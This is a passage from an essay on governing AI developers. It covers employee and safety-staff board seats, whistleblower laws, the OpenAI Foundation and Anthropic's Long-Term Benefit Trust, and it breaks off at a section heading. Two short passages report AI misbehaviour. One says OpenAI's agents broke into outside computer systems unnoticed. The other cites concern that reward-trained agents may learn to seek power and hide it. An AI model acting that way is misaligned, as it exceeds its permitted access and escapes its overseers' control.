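They weighed these gains against the delays, which nearly every manager in the interviews complained about. They compared the problem to American football, in which a team can stop to agree on its next move or keep playing. Suppose that with 30 seconds left the team has time for either one planned throw or two hurried ones. If a planned throw succeeds half the time and a hurried one 29% of the time, at least one of the two hurried throws succeeds in 49.6% of cases, so planning is slightly better. This calculation suits a company choosing between one carefully planned product and two quick attempts. It understates the value of planning for a dangerous AI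 model, because a failed throw only loses the team a chance to score, while a bad release could hurt people outside the company.

### A second chamber

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, thinks a company is a kind of government and that its employees should have a share in governing it. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, applies this to AI. She argues that regulators know much less about AI systems than the companies do, and find out later. They will therefore either write rules so heavy that they stifle good work along with bad, or let the companies shape the rules. In her view, whistleblower protection isn't enough, because companies can offset it with generous departure packages that require silence. She adds that a car has a clear purpose and a short list of safety features, whereas developers keep deciding what an AI system is for and how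 it should work, so oversight has to happen as they make those decisions. Employees, whom she calls "the real experts in the field", are the people who are there and understand the decisions.

She compares shareholders to British landowners, and argues that a House of Lords made up of landowners would now look absurd without a House of Commons to balance it. She would prefer worker cooperatives, but proposes a second chamber elected by employees, which existing companies could adopt. The two chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and each could veto major strategic decisions.

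Ferreras's system would give employees more power than half the seats on an ordinary board. Suppose a board has five shareholder directors and five employee directors, and all the shareholder directors and two of the employee directors support a release. An ordinary majority vote would pass it seven to three. Under Ferreras's system it would fail, because most of the employee chamber opposed it. Employees also would not face a casting vote like the one that breaks ties at Germany's largest companies.

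Some of her premises are too strong. She writes that management's only stated duty is to maximize shareholder value, which is not true of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. Her argument that regulators cannot keep up is also weaker if employees can tell regulators what the companies know.

The most serious difficulty is that AI employees represent only themselves. The House of Commons gained its authority by representing the people who had to live under its laws. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems or are affected by them, but only a few thousand build them. An employee chamber would be more like a second house elected by the civil service. Its members would understand the subject very well, but they would be well paid, often hold shares in the company, and have no obligation to the public. Ferreras writes that employees hold ethical concerns that society wants to see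 reflected in AI, but she doesn't explain in the essay why their concerns should match society's.

A supporter could answer that employees only need to add some concern for outsiders that a board elected by shareholders lacks, even if they don't represent the public perfectly. There is some evidence that employees would do this. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter in 2026 opposing a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use the company's AI for classified work, and they had nothing obvious to gain from signing. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs well over 150,000 people, so the letter may be weak evidence of whom the whole workforce would elect.

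Freeman and Lazear's work on representation gives another reason for caution. If 60% of employees hold one view and the company picks one representative at random, that person has a 40% chance of holding the minority view. With five representatives, the chance that most of them hold it is still about 32%. If employees elect their representatives instead, people who dislike their jobs or hold unusual views are more likely to stand, and the majority can win every seat if everyone votes for all of them. Safety staff are a small part of any large developer, so an election among all employees might leave them without a seat, or give them one only because few others wanted it.

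### Bills and shareholder proposals

Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, would require every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter and reserve at least 40% of its board seats for employee directors. Delaware law would then no longer decide whether these companies must have employee directors. All directors would have to consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Congress has not passed the bill.

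*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (October 2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff under Bernie Sanders, connected the idea to AI. It recommended that employees at large corporations elect at least 45% of the board and that the companies give workers at least 20% of their stock over ten years. The staff were mainly concerned about jobs. They asked ChatGPT to judge from federal job descriptions which tasks machines could take over, and reported that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, though they acknowledged the method's limits. They also wrote that employee directors would improve morale and productivity and reduce absenteeism, but cited no study.

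A law giving employees "at least 45%" of board seats would make them a minority at some companies and a majority at others, unless it rounded down or fixed the number of seats. On a board of eleven, five employee directors make up 45.5%, so they could not pass or block anything without other directors' votes. On a board of nine, four make up only 44.4%, so the company would need five, which is a majority. Warren's 40% would keep employees in the minority on boards of seven, nine or eleven.

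The senators' staff want employees to help decide how companies use AI on their own workforce. Whether an AI developer should release a dangerous model is a different question, and employee directors might be less interested in it than in workplace issues, especially if a delay would lead to job losses.

Shareholders can also ask a company to consider employee directors even where no law requires them. In 2019 a shareholder proposed that Microsoft report on ways to put employees on its board. In 2022 Amazon shareholders voted on whether the company's first list of candidates for new board seats should include hourly employees. Neither proposal would have created a seat, and shareholders rejected both. Jensen and Meckling would see these votes as evidence that shareholders expected the change to cost more than it was worth. Freeman and Lazear would expect the same votes even if the change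 would have increased the total value, because shareholders would have received less themselves, as in the example where their 80 becomes 72.

### What employees at AI developers have asked for

In 2018, thousands of Google employees walked out to protest against the company's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers' demands included an employee representative on the board. Google changed some of its policies on harassment complaints but did not appoint an employee representative to its board.

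No union or staff group at an AI developer seems to have publicly asked for a board seat in 2026, although employees have organised more this year than in any previous year. The most advanced campaign is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, 98% of the DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted to seek recognition for the union, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore its deleted commitment on weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Only union members were covered by the vote, and Google said at the time that its staff had not voted to unionise.

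tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reported that DeepMind refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that binds the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, put the number of employees covered at about 1,000. By the start of December a ballot was approaching, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number at 1,200.

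DeepMind's managers maintain that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts employees work on. British law gives them some support, because a union that wins compulsory recognition gets the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and the employer decides whether to discuss anything else. The ballot would therefore not force DeepMind to discuss the employees' main grievances. A director votes on such matters, which is the best argument for adding a board seat to the employees' demands. But DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders control most of its votes, and a director of a subsidiary could not overrule the parent company on a military contract.

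Elsewhere, employees have mostly asked governments or their own executives to act. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition asking the US government to support international work on slowing automated AI development, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so the petition did little to challenge management. In September, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risks of AI, employees at several developers used private chats and dinners to discuss how to organise, and some urged their executives to pause. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) described one of the groups involved, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards.

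Organisers may have decided that they don't need board seats. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that a company would negotiate with a dozen who threatened to leave. American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. A credible threat to leave could well influence a release more than one vote on a board of nine. Unlike a board seat, though, the threat works only if the researchers know about the danger before the release.

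One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were drawn to organising because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power. This account is second-hand, but people with that worry are more likely to demand board seats than people who object to a particular military contract.

### Obstacles in American law

An American developer that wanted to give employees a formal role could run into labour law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars employers from dominating or funding a "labor organization". Congress was responding to companies that had set up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. The act defines the term broadly, to include any committee in which employees take part and that deals with the employer over pay, hours or working conditions. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that an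 Indiana manufacturer called Electromation had broken it by setting up joint committees of employees and managers to discuss issues such as absenteeism and pay.

A single employee director probably isn't a labour organisation, because a director helps run the company and doesn't bargain with it. But a company-funded staff council that nominates the director, meets monthly and passes on complaints would look a lot like Electromation's committees if it discussed pay or workloads. Limiting the council to AI safety would help, but that is hard to do. Astral Codex Ten points out that many safety questions, such as how many people work on the safety team, are also questions about working conditions. This overlap helps employees who want legal protection for a protest, but makes sponsoring a council on the same subjects riskier for a company. A union could run the elections instead, but hardly any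 employees at American AI developers belong to one.

A second problem is that employee directors have a personal interest in the company's salaries, share grants and layoffs, and a union official on the board would be on both sides of pay negotiations. Boards usually leave such decisions to directors with no personal interest in them. This practice would have little effect on safety decisions, but it would seriously weaken Sanders's proposal. It could exclude employee directors from decisions about replacing employees with AI, which he most wants them to influence and on which their own jobs may depend. A law requiring employee directors could specify that being an employee is not by itself a conflict of interest, but a company that created the seats voluntarily would not have that protection.

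The duty of confidentiality would also probably stop an employee director at a Delaware company from telling the staff what the board discussed. If the company's shares are publicly traded, employees who received inside information could not legally trade on it, which matters a great deal to people paid partly in shares. European works councils have a milder confidentiality problem, because employers give them some information in confidence but let them discuss the rest.

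The board could agree in advance on what an employee director may report, such as whether the board reviewed a model's safety tests and how the directors voted. Otherwise, a director who had argued for months against a release would have to run for re-election without being able to tell voters about it.

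## The case for a board seat for safety staff

Some people would reserve a board seat for safety staff, because an election among all employees might leave them without a director. Supporters need to show that safety staff know things the board should hear before it decides and probably won't hear any other way. Their case doesn't depend on showing that employees have earned a share of control.

### What a board doesn't know to ask

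Employees whose pay is cut know it, and many will complain, but a hospital that criminals might attack with next month's AI model can't complain, because it knows nothing about the model. Only a few people inside the company know about the danger, and their managers have reasons to play it down. Delaying the release costs revenue this quarter, whereas the attack may never happen, and if it does, the hospital will suffer most of the harm. Even an honest manager might think a bad test result was a fluke and leave it out of a ten-page summary.

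Delaware directors can demand almost any company record, but they have to know what to ask for. Suppose a developer runs 400 tests before a release, the board's papers cover 10 of them, and 2 of the other 390 show a serious danger. A director who picks 20 of those 390 at random and reads the full results has about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. A director who talks to the people who ran the tests can ask for the dangerous results straight away.

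Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". His complaint about priorities fits the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone kept a test result from the board.

Safety staff can also tell the board only what they know. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A director from the safety staff could not have reported a break-in that the staff had not noticed, but might have asked beforehand how well the company had sealed off its test systems.

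Safety staff may overstate danger because their budgets and status grow when the company takes it seriously. A board that listened only to them would probably hold back some harmless models. But boards already hear constantly from managers who benefit from releases. Directors who hear from both sides should be better informed, as long as they can judge the technical claims.

### Four designs

Shareholders elect the directors of a Delaware company, so a board seat reserved for safety staff needs a legal arrangement. The company could give each member of the safety staff one share of a special class that elects a director, and take the share back when they leave the team. The main shareholders could also sign an agreement to elect whoever is head of safety, as start-up investors often do for the chief executive. A board observer needs only a contract, and shareholders can elect an outside expert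 in the ordinary way.

| Design | Who chooses the person | Who can end the role | Vote | Right to see company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director elected by safety staff | Safety staff | Safety staff, except in cases of misconduct | Yes | Yes |
| Head of safety as director by office | Usually the chief executive | Usually the chief executive, by giving someone else the job | Yes | Yes |
| Non-voting observer | Usually the board | Usually the board, under the contract | No | Only what the contract grants |
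| Outside safety expert | Shareholders, or a nonprofit or trust that controls the board | The same people | Yes | Yes |

An elected director would probably hear the most from staff. The engineer whose manager buried the cyberattack result might not dare to write to the chair of the board but could mention it over lunch to a colleague who was a director. The director could then demand the result and show it to the board before the release.

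Managers could defeat this design by changing who votes. Suppose a developer has 60 safety staff, of whom 40 would elect a critic of management and 20 would prefer someone more agreeable. If managers move 25 engineers who do routine security work into the safety department, and they all support the agreeable candidate, that candidate wins 45 to 40. Managers could also close the department. OpenAI broke up Leike's team in 2024 after he and its other leader resigned. Nobody has suggested that it did so to influence an election, but a company could easily remove voters in the same way.

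The head of safety knows less about any one test than the person who ran it, but sees every team's results and knows what management plans to do next. OpenAI's board had a similar insider in 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. But the chief executive usually hires the head of safety, and could choose someone who rarely objects. The head is also a manager, and might be the one who left out the engineer's result. Banks face a similar problem with their chief risk officers, and the Federal Reserve requires those at large American banks to report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI developer could go further and let only its outside directors hire or dismiss the head of safety.

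An observer hears what managers tell the board and can correct it immediately. In the engineer's case, an observer from the safety staff would notice that the papers omitted cyberattacks. But managers could hold the real discussion in a session closed to observers, or decline to renew the contract.

Outside experts don't depend on the chief executive for their careers, and they know enough to recognise a weak test. OpenAI made one such expert, the Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, a director in 2024. But an expert who visits a few times a year relies on what the company chooses to show. Managers can send a polished summary, or so many documents that nobody could read them all. They can also join the committee that oversees safety, as Altman did when OpenAI (2024) created one. The expert would learn much more with a right to talk to any member of the safety staff without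 a manager present, and staff would be more likely to come forward if the company told them about that right.

### Who counts, who can dismiss them, and what they own

If safety staff elect a board member, someone has to decide who can vote, which is difficult because safety work is hard to separate from the rest of an AI developer's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI follow human intentions, and developers now use it to make commercial chatbots more useful. A researcher who works on it could reasonably claim a vote, but so could hundreds of colleagues who have given little thought to AI's dangers.

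The whistleblower rules in California's frontier safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, use a narrower definition, covering employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company could use this definition for its list of voters, but its managers would still decide who had those responsibilities. An outside body, such as the company's financial auditor, could keep the list and refuse to update it for last-minute transfers.

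Dismissal is a more direct threat. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali et al. point out that hardly anyone could prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

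If a safety director must be a current employee, the company could make an exception that lets a director who loses their job finish the term. It could also require the outside directors to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently reported a danger. These rules would protect the director's seat better than their career, since a dismissed director could stay on the board but would no longer work at the company.

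Safety staff who hold shares have the same financial reason to favour releases as their colleagues do. Suppose a safety director owns $4 million of the company's shares, and delaying a model would reduce their value by 5%, or $200,000. If the model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that halves the company's value, releasing it costs the director an expected $20,000. The director would expect to lose ten times as much from the delay as from the release, even if the accident would kill people.

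Companies can also use shares to keep former employees quiet. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement forbade them even to admit that it existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on Willison's blog. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

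A company could buy a safety director's shares at a fixed price before the director takes office, so that delaying a model would not cost the director money. This could be expensive, and shareholders might distrust a director who no longer gained from the company's success. Appointing an outside expert who has never held shares would be easier.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government, where he remains a senior technical adviser. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI and, according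 to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, makes the final decision on releases.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore has a vote only at the nonprofit. He is an outside expert rather than an employee director, because OpenAI's staff did not elect him and he had not worked there for five years.

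In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI if it "rises to the occasion". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of the risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He feared that companies would soon automate AI research, so that each generation of AI would quickly build a better one. He was also concerned that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

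Christiano's government job drew criticism. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported a wider complaint that AI companies recruit senior officials to influence regulation. Christiano has promised to stay out of government work on OpenAI and all model evaluations. This reduces the conflict of interest, but the government also can't use one of its experts to test any developer's models.

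Some AI safety researchers objected that people who become affiliated with OpenAI stop criticising it frankly. One of them, formerly affiliated with the company, said they had done the same. Christiano confirmed in an online discussion that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement and had not spoken about it publicly before. He added that he holds no OpenAI shares.

Christiano's statement counts against the charge, since he criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI by name, on the day he joined. But he wrote it before he had seen much from the inside, and he will have to keep most of what he learns confidential. Kolter, who chairs the committee, had not commented publicly on the break-ins by OpenAI's agents when Christiano joined, according to Cadena 3. Kolter may have pressed managers a lot or very little in private. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers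 by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard outsiders can't yet judge whether his own appointment has made OpenAI safer.

### Channels that don't need a seat

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after the other channels had failed, but they did not ask for a board seat.

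The letter's main proposal would help the engineer by allowing them to write to the board without giving a name. But the directors would then have to weigh an anonymous claim against a named manager's explanation. A safety director could question the manager, demand the test data and be present while the board decided.

SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers, but only dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, as Sayidali and colleagues note. It also protects staff who report violations of the law itself. A model that helped criminals shut down one hospital and injure 20 patients would fall below the threshold. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. That gives the board some of the information a safety director would bring, but an engineer's concern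 about a release due next week might need to reach the board within days.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law, so the hospital example would probably qualify. They would only need to reasonably believe the danger was real, and could report it inside the company or to the government. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

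Grassley's AI whistleblower bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

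California's law could change as well. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bring state frontier safety laws under federal control and require outside organisations to review the largest developers, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By November, one of its sponsors was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

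Whistleblower laws protect people after they decide to speak, and many never do, because a legal claim for lost pay is a poor substitute for a job they like. The laws also don't require the board to act on a report. Their main advantage over a board seat is that they let information leave the company. If the directors hear about the cyberattack result and approve the release anyway, a protected engineer can tell the government.

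Developers can also bring in outsiders to look for dangers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but test models inside the developer. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who can run the models might find the engineer's result independently, and a manager could not remove it from the evaluator's notes. But evaluators may miss what staff learn from months of working on a model, and a developer could limit their access or end the arrangement if it had kept the right to do so.

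President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. A board committee of independent directors would receive reports from all of them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord sets no single testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

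On paper, the accord gives a board much of what supporters of a safety seat want, because the staff who run the safety controls would report to directors. But the wording quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) leaves two gaps. The committee must make sure that the company fixes "any issues identified", which wouldn't cover a result that a manager left out of the reports. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company whose controls are too weak could pass every year as long as they worked as designed.

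A safety director could tell the committee that the controls were too weak, and vote to strengthen them. If the other directors disagreed, the safety director would lose the vote and would generally have to keep the dispute confidential. The federal bill covers employees and contractors, so it might not protect an outside director, who is probably neither. A safety director who was also an employee would have a better claim to its protection, but would still risk being fired.

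## The case for an independent board: nonprofits and trusts

A safety director can lose every vote if the people who chose the other directors want a model released. Shareholders gain when an AI developer grows fast, and so do employees who hold shares, but a hospital whose computers are disabled by an attack using the developer's model gains nothing from that growth. Some people conclude that most of the board should be chosen by people with no financial stake in the company, rather than by shareholders or employees.

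Anthropic made this argument in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 announcement of the trust. Customers, workers and suppliers can ask for terms that reflect the harm a company does them, but the public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic's directors may weigh that harm because the company is a public benefit corporation, but they have little incentive to do so if only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them.

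The $200 million release with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage was a good bet for shareholders. A director who counted everyone's losses would weigh the $200 million against an expected $500 million of damage and vote no. If shareholders elect that director, they can replace them the following year.

Williamson would have left it to the government to protect people outside the company. But Anthropic argues that AI is advancing so fast that the kinds of laws that restrain other dangerous industries have not caught up.

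### What a nonprofit may not do

Hansmann, who doubted that employees with different jobs could govern a large company, had earlier developed a theory of nonprofits. "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980) defines a nonprofit as an organization that may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. It may earn profits and pay these people reasonable salaries, but it must spend the rest on its purpose.

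Hansmann thought the rule against nonprofits distributing profits was most useful where customers cannot check what they are paying for. Suppose someone gives $100 to feed people in a distant famine. A company with shareholders could send $40 of food and pay its owners $60, and the donor would probably never know. A nonprofit's managers could also send only $40 of food, but they could not lawfully keep the other $60, so they have less reason to cheat. Hansmann explained nonprofit nursing homes in a similar way, since the relative who pays often isn't there to see the care.

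AI safety somewhat resembles the famine example. Customers can see whether a model writes good code, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer ran 400 safety tests or whether it ignored the two that went badly. Owners who can keep whatever the company saves on testing have a reason to skimp.

The comparison is limited because donors can refuse to give to a company with shareholders, whereas the hospital never chose to have anything to do with the developer. Hansmann also listed among the main weaknesses of nonprofits that they cannot sell shares, so they must rely on gifts, loans and their own earnings. An AI developer needs far more money than those sources provide. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock market filing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit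 subsidiary four years later to bring in investors.

At such a company, Hansmann's rule binds only the handful of directors or trustees at the top. The chief executive, engineers and investors below them can all get rich from a release, so the directors or trustees have to provide the restraint that the rule provides throughout an ordinary nonprofit.

### Nobody with money at stake

Three years after Hansmann's article, the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen asked who keeps the managers of a nonprofit honest. In "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983), they argued that managers should propose decisions and carry them out, but that other people should approve the proposals and check the results unless the managers bear most of the financial consequences. In a listed company the board does this, and it risks a takeover if it does it badly.

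A nonprofit has no residual claimants, so no owner can take the donors' gifts. But nobody can buy a nonprofit and replace its board either. Fama and Jensen therefore expected nonprofits that live on donations to have few, if any, managers as voting directors. They expected to find major donors on the board instead, serving without pay, whose own gifts would be wasted if the managers did a poor job.

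The trustees of an AI developer have usually put no money into it. Suppose the accountant's chief executive is costing the company $50 million through contracts with a firm he secretly owns. An investment fund with 4% of the shares would save $2 million by stopping him, enough to pay for some lawyers. A trustee would save nothing and would have to spend weeks in a quarrel with someone they need to work with. Conscience and reputation may be enough to make a trustee act, as they are at many charities. Even so, an independent board is better suited to the engineer's problem than to the accountant's, because it has no financial reason to want a dangerous release but also none to look for theft.

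Nobody with money at stake watches the directors either. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, call the result "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper described in Fortune (Gioino, 2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, whose market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had been trying to prevent.

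The loss of market value is weaker evidence than it looks, because Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after investors learned of its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The directors' failure to get what they wanted is clearer evidence. Fried thinks the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired Altman and had to take him back. He adds that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, adopted such a structure when they left to start their own companies.

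### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion at the time.

That stake makes the Foundation a less disinterested owner. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation's $130 billion of shares would lose $6.5 billion, leaving it that much less for charitable grants. Its directors could not have kept the money, but they might still mind losing it. But the stake also gives the Foundation a strong reason to stop managers wasting the company's money, the motive that Fama and Jensen found missing in nonprofits.

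OpenAI could not easily restructure without the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because they supervise charities. Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, on conditions. The main ones in the Delaware attorney general's statement are these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.
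- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The chair of that committee may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
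- The attorney general must receive advance notice of major changes to how OpenAI governs itself.

The first condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, which would let the directors favor profits. The conditions also give the public a representative, because an attorney general can take a charity to court.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino that this would make little difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to concentrate on safety and the committee keeps its veto. But he argued that the directors are not really more constrained than they were in 2023. Nearly every Foundation director, including Altman, also sits on the company's board. If that board approves a reckless release, most of the people who could overrule it will have just approved it. Fama and Jensen wanted different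 people to propose a decision and to check it, but at OpenAI mostly the same people make the company's decisions and check them for the Foundation.

The requirement for two separate directors is meant to help with this. Christiano and Kolter, the committee's chair, meet it, which may explain why Christiano has a vote only at the Foundation. He has less influence over the company's ordinary business than a full director would, but he can review its safety decisions without having taken part in them. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that two others who joined in 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, got seats on both boards.

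Their appointments came as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a listing in June. OpenAI said it had made no final decision on timing, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks it will be ready in 2027.

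Fried worried less about the missing word than about a stock market listing, which could create pressure to change the conditions. If investors would pay much less for OpenAI because of its structure, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general for changes. They could refuse, but both are elected, and a successor to either might care less about the agreement than the official who made it.

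### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, have no financial interest in the company. Their trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors but pays it nothing.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. An ordinary trust manages property for particular people, such as a dead parent's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim, in this case the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. They mention no similar right for the public, so the people the Trust is meant to protect may be unable to enforce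 it.

#### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Only Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, remains from the original five. Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 to work for the US government.

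As of 21 October 2026, Shah's colleagues on the Trust were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of them is an AI safety researcher. After reading the prospectus, thezvi thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A former central banker knows a lot about supervising powerful institutions, but might not spot the flaws in a test of whether a model can deceive its developers.

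The fifth place was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours as a trustee. But trustees who know that the company may offer them a senior job have some financial interest in pleasing it, and banning them from taking such jobs for a few years would be a simple fix.

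#### The directors they elect

At first the Trust could choose one of five directors. Its power grew in stages, and by October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held the board's seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

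The Trust's fourth seat had been vacant since May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. That left the board split three to three, and the chief executive could break a tie. For at least four months, the Trust had a majority of the seats but not of the votes. It could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that, under the terms of the listing, the nominating committee must agree to the appointment or removal of the director in one of the Trust's four seats. Founders are expected to control that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither has worked in AI safety, unlike Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's committee.

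#### What they hear before a launch

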